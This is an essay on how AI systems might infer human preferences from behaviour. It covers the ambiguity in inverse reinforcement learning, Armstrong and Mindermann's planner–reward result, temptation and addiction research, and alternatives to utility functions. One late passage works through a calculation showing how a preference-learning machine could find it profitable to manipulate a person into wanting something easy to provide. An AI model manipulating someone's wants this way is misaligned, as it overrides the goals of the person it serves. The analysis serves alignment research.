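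They find that small errors in the observer's assumptions can also be serious, notably errors about the discount factor or about where actions lead. For example, if Φ at the café were 400 instead of 4, walking there would have a reward of 199 and staying there −198. With γ at 0.5, going to the café and staying there still gives a total of 1. But with γ at 0.51, the total falls to about −7, so a machine that plans with that value will keep her at home.

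Better data can reduce the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards up to a constant. If we saw what the tea drinker did on days when someone offered her a lift, we could learn whether she liked the walk. However, the proof applies only if we know how she turns her rewards into choices.

### Does she want the tea?

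*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) dropped that assumption. It describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a "planner" that turns rewards into a policy. The planner includes her reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair fits her policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose someone takes tea whenever tea and coffee are on offer. At least three pairs fit:

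| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | She takes what she wants most |
| Coffee | She takes what she wants least |
| Nothing | She takes tea by reflex |

Watching a person in more situations won't help the machine choose between pairs of planner and reward function, because each pair can specify what she does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine knows her whole policy, π, in advance, so it has nothing left to learn from her behaviour. Even then, any reward function fits, since some planner ignores the rewards and produces π. A machine that tries to serve her without further assumptions could do very badly, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

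Scientists often face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can calculate her policy from it by applying the planner to the rewards. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. The reflex pair consists of the policy and a reward of 0 everywhere, which adds very little. It is therefore among the simplest pairs.
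3. For any pair (p, R), there is another in which she wants the opposite and the planner reverses her wants before acting on them. This adds only two minus signs, so "wants tea and chooses well" is about as simple as "wants coffee and chooses badly".
4. The pair that people would think reasonable has to include a great deal about her mistakes, so it is probably more complex than the reflex pair.

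The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the fourth is a conjecture, and support it with examples such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of each person's social security number. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strong their anchoring is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

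The argument shows less about reflexes than it may seem to. If the tea drinker imagines each drink and compares them, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might do the same. What we called a reflex in the "reflex" pair would then include a comparison of drinks. So we might still learn a good deal about how she chooses by looking for the simplest program, but we would not learn which parts of it to call her wants, or whether to put a minus sign in front of them.

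Armstrong and Mindermann are only partly right to describe their result as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. If preferences are real mental states, whether the tea drinker wants tea is a question of fact, and the difficulty is inferring the answer from her behaviour. Hume's point applies when someone has to decide which of her wants a machine ought to satisfy.

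### Evidence beyond the choices

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them would let a machine infer the rest.

One approach is to specify the mistakes people tend to make. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They considered people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation, and wrote a program that inferred a person's preferences and her biases together. In one of their examples, someone sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in, even though another branch of the same shop was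 closer to where she started.

To see why she might do this, suppose a doughnut is worth 12 to her and a salad 24, and she divides each value by 1 plus the number of minutes she has to wait for it. From her starting point, the nearer doughnut shop is three minutes away, the one on her route is four, and the café is six.

| Option | Value when she sets off | Value outside the shop on her route |
|---|---|---|
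| Doughnut from the nearer shop | 12 ÷ 4 = 3 | Less than 12 |
| Doughnut from the shop on her route | 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 | 12 |
| Salad | 24 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.4 | 24 ÷ 3 = 8 |

Suppose a woman sets off to get a salad, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and eats a doughnut instead. A program that allows only for random mistakes would probably infer that she likes doughnuts best and took a strange route to get one. A program that allows for temptation can explain both the route and the doughnut. If she later takes a longer route to avoid the shop, that is further evidence that she would rather have the salad.

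This improves on assuming that people err at random, which goes wrong when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. But the program can only find biases that somebody has included. Researchers could instead have a machine learn how people err. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and concluded that it had significant practical difficulties. Neither approach can settle whether giving in to the doughnut was a mistake. Someone could say that she likes doughnuts best when she can smell them, and that this is as much her preference as the one she had at home.

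We could also ask her what she wants. Speech is good evidence in ordinary life, but Armstrong and Mindermann count it as another kind of behaviour, and a person who says "I'd love some tea" might say it by reflex. To learn from what she says, the machine has to assume that she usually knows what she wants and means what she says. That seems a reasonable assumption about drinks but is less safe for harder questions, because people's answers about their own values can depend on the order of the questions. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in the Allais puzzle were rational. The participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

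The most direct evidence would come from looking inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one hand he could hold would beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants his money and thinks the cards favour her, or perhaps because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and his confidence has convinced her that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but her call fits both.

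If we could read the program that Alice runs, we could tell whether she wanted money or Bob, even though she would make the same move either way. If she wanted money, the program would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. If she wanted Bob, it would estimate her chance from his behaviour and call if it was below a half. We could also find out by watching her play when she knew his cards, but only if we assumed that she would then act sensibly on what she wanted.

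Reading the program requires an assumption too, because the line that seems to calculate her chance of winning might have a misleading label, and a brain has no labels. But experiments like those on monkeys and Gemma can provide evidence that a record of choices leaves out. If someone could lower the value the tea drinker gives to tea, the result would probably depend on which of the three explanations of her choice is right. She would drink less tea if she wanted it, more if she always took what she wanted least, and the same amount if she were acting by reflex.

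### What each reading leaves to learn

If a utility function only summarizes choices, there is no further fact about whether the tea drinker secretly wants coffee. A function that gives tea the higher number describes the same choices as a function that gives coffee the higher number, combined with a planner that picks the option with the lower number. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem then disappears, and a machine that can predict her choices has learned everything there is to learn about her preferences.

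But the machine would still have to act in situations she has never faced, and there would be no answer there either. Suppose it could redesign her city or alter her memory. We could define her preference as whatever she would choose if offered these things, but her choice may depend on how they were described, as people's rankings of bets depend on whether they are choosing or setting a price. The machine's designers would have to decide which description to use, so extending the function to these situations would be partly their decision. *link thoughts on defining human preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people working on AI safety may put too much weight on "discovering our preferences" and too little on "creating our preferences". On the choice-summary reading, "creating" is a good description of extending the function beyond the choices she has made.

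On the preference-summary reading, the machine is learning about a real state of a person, and it must also infer her beliefs. Suppose coffee has a utility of 10 for her, tea 6 and a wasted trip to a broken coffee machine 0. She thinks the coffee machine has only a 30% chance of working, so trying it has an expected utility of 3 and she takes tea. In fact it works 90% of the time. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer who made that assumption would conclude that 0.9 × u(coffee) is less than 6, so u(coffee) is less than 6.7. He would underestimate how much she likes coffee because he missed her mistake about the coffee machine.

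This can happen on a larger scale. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling travel, warns that if a model leaves out people's beliefs and constraints, their effects can end up in the learned reward. If commuters avoid a bridge because they haven't heard that it has reopened, a route planner may wrongly infer that they dislike the bridge and keep sending them elsewhere.

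Sometimes an observer can assume what people want and infer what they believe instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants to win the game. With the reward fixed, they could use the direction of the serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. This is harder to do for a person's whole life, because nobody knows in advance what counts as success.

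On the causal reading, there is a further fact about what quantity, if any, produces her choices. A machine might learn every choice she would ever make without learning this fact, just as two ticket machines can give the same result for every ticket but calculate different scores. Several quantities might also produce her choices. In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser discussed the hypothesis that the brain has three systems for valuing actions. One plans by considering consequences, one repeats what has worked before, and one produces built-in responses such as approaching food. People might violate the axioms of expected utility because these systems conflict. Muehlhauser suggested that if people would side with the planning system on reflection, its values might be something like a hidden utility function.

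Some evidence supports the division between planning and habit. In experiments Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, which he then made unattractive by pairing them with illness. Rats that had pressed the lever 100 times now pressed it less, but rats that had pressed it 500 times kept pressing much as before. An observer who saw only the second group might have concluded that they still wanted the sugar.

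Muehlhauser's "maybe" is important because the planning system might not have consistent values either, and people might sometimes side with another system. For example, someone who jumps back from a snake before thinking is usually glad she did. Even if we found three systems in the brain, we still wouldn't know which to obey. To decide that, Muehlhauser relies on what people would endorse on reflection, which is a further fact about them and may not be stable.

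### Should a machine serve whatever causes our choices?

Even if scientists found a single quantity that produced someone's choices, we might not want a machine to satisfy it. Addiction is the clearest case. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure it gets from having it. The two usually go together, but experiments can separate them.

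Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, as human babies do. Berridge and Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, and the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them. They still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. In a later experiment, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues studied mice with unusually high dopamine levels. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster than normal mice but didn't seem to enjoy it more.

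Facial reactions are an indirect measure of pleasure, and a rat's interest in sugar is very different from a person's values. But there is similar evidence in people. In 1991, Richard Lamb and colleagues reported that men with a history of heroin use would work for a low dose of morphine even though they rated its effects no differently from a placebo's.

In Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction, drugs make the wanting system oversensitive, so addicts can want a drug more and more while liking it less. If the theory is right, wanting passes the test for the causal reading in these cases, because changing it changes what the addict does. A machine that tried to satisfy this wanting would bring the addict the drug.

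It doesn't follow that the machine should maximise liking instead. A person who is training for a marathon or nursing a sick parent may get little pleasure from it and still think it worth doing. Philosophers had already argued on other grounds that we shouldn't equate a person's good with whatever motivates her. Berridge and Robinson's work gives us another reason not to, but it doesn't establish what her good is.

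A machine can also change what moves a person. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could be tempting even for a machine that tries to learn what she wants. It could manipulate her into wanting something easy to provide, and her later behaviour would fit two explanations. Either she now has a new goal, which the machine can satisfy, or the machine has overridden the goal she had. Suppose that if the machine leaves her alone, she will score 0.5 out of 1 by either account. If it manipulates her, she will score 1 on the new goal and 0.49 on the old one. A machine that thinks there is a 5% chance that the new goal is the right one to count will give manipulation an expected score of

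0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.49 ≈ 0.516,

which is more than 0.5. To avoid this, its designers have to tell it that wants it has created don't count, and the same behaviour would fit a machine with different instructions.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to judge people's welfare from their choices without assuming that the choices are consistent. They describe a choice by the options available and the conditions in which someone makes it, such as the time of day or the wording of a question. They count x as better than y for her only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

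This rule doesn't rank salad against doughnuts for the woman who sets off for a salad, because she chooses salad at home and doughnuts outside the shop. If she never goes hungry when she could have either, the rule ranks both above eating nothing. It never ranks one option above another because of a choice she would reverse in other conditions. But if her choices vary a lot, it will leave many options unranked, and a machine that followed it would often have no guidance.

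Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an economist to discard some choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. They had already applied a similar idea to drugs in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), where they argued that addictive substances interfere with the brain's ability to forecast pleasure. On their account, a smoker who lights up when she smells smoke is often making a mistake even by her own standards. If an economist discards those choices and she refuses cigarettes in all the others, he can conclude that she is better off not smoking.

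This approach uses knowledge of what causes choices to help decide which choices to trust, and the trusted choices determine what is good for her. So a brain signal would never replace her ranking, which should reassure anyone who shares Fumagalli's doubts. But discarding a choice still takes judgement. It is fairly clear that someone who can't read the menu has misunderstood her options, but much less clear that the woman outside the doughnut shop has, since she knows exactly what a doughnut is.

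### Doing without a single utility function

Some philosophers and AI researchers think these difficulties come from looking for the wrong thing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises what it calls the preferentist approach. Supporters of this approach assume that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that AI systems should therefore satisfy the preferences of one or more people.

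One of their objections is that a preference leaves out most of what a value means to someone. Two people may both refuse to sell a house, one because it was her mother's and the other because he expects prices to rise. A ranking of "keep" above "sell" describes both. They would react differently to a forecast of falling prices, and a machine that understood their reasons could tell which of them would want to hear about it. An economist could separate them by describing the options in more detail, but would first have to find out what those details were.

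Another objection is that people's values may not fit on one scale. A person choosing between a career and more time with her children may have no exchange rate between the two, just as Thornley's agent has none between the egg and the album. If a machine fits a single utility function to her choices, that function will imply an exchange rate anyway, and the machine may act on it with great confidence.

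Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit their social roles, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. A good accountant keeps accurate books, follows the law, explains the options and leaves most decisions to her client, without trying to maximise the client's utility. An AI assistant in a similar role wouldn't need a complete theory of its client's values, and it would have a reason to refuse when a client wanted help to harm someone else.

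This proposal handles the case of the addict well, because an assistant with a duty of care can decline to order more drugs without first deciding whether the addict's wanting or her reflective judgement is her true utility function. It also brings into the open the kind of decision that, in value learning, can be hidden in the choice of a planner or a prior. But standards need interpretation, and a machine could misunderstand "act in the client's interests" in as many ways as it could misunderstand the client's behaviour. Negotiation doesn't remove disagreement either, since people who disagree about what matters will often disagree about what an assistant's duties should be.

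The assistant would still need to know what its client prefers. If she asks for a route to work, it has to weigh the length of the journey against the traffic and the hills, and a reward function is a convenient way to do this. The Google Maps researchers improved people's routes without settling what human values are. In a task like this, an error in the reward function delays someone by a few minutes, and she can choose another road. So there is a good case for keeping utility functions as approximations in limited settings, where many past choices resemble the new ones and people can correct the result.

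Armstrong later defended a more ambitious use of them. In the research he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, an AI system does most of the inferring of a person's preferences, while human designers supply the assumptions and definitions. His plan doesn't require that the person already has a single utility function, because the designers' rules for resolving conflicts among her preferences help to create it. Someone who thinks that her values have no common scale can object that the result isn't hers. Armstrong could answer that a powerful machine will have to make trade-offs on her behalf anyway, and that it is better to make them by rules people have examined.

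That answer is stronger for decisions that can't wait. The machine that doesn't know whether the tea drinker enjoys her walk could average the two reward functions and act on the result, but if the decision can wait, it could also ask her whether she would like a lift.
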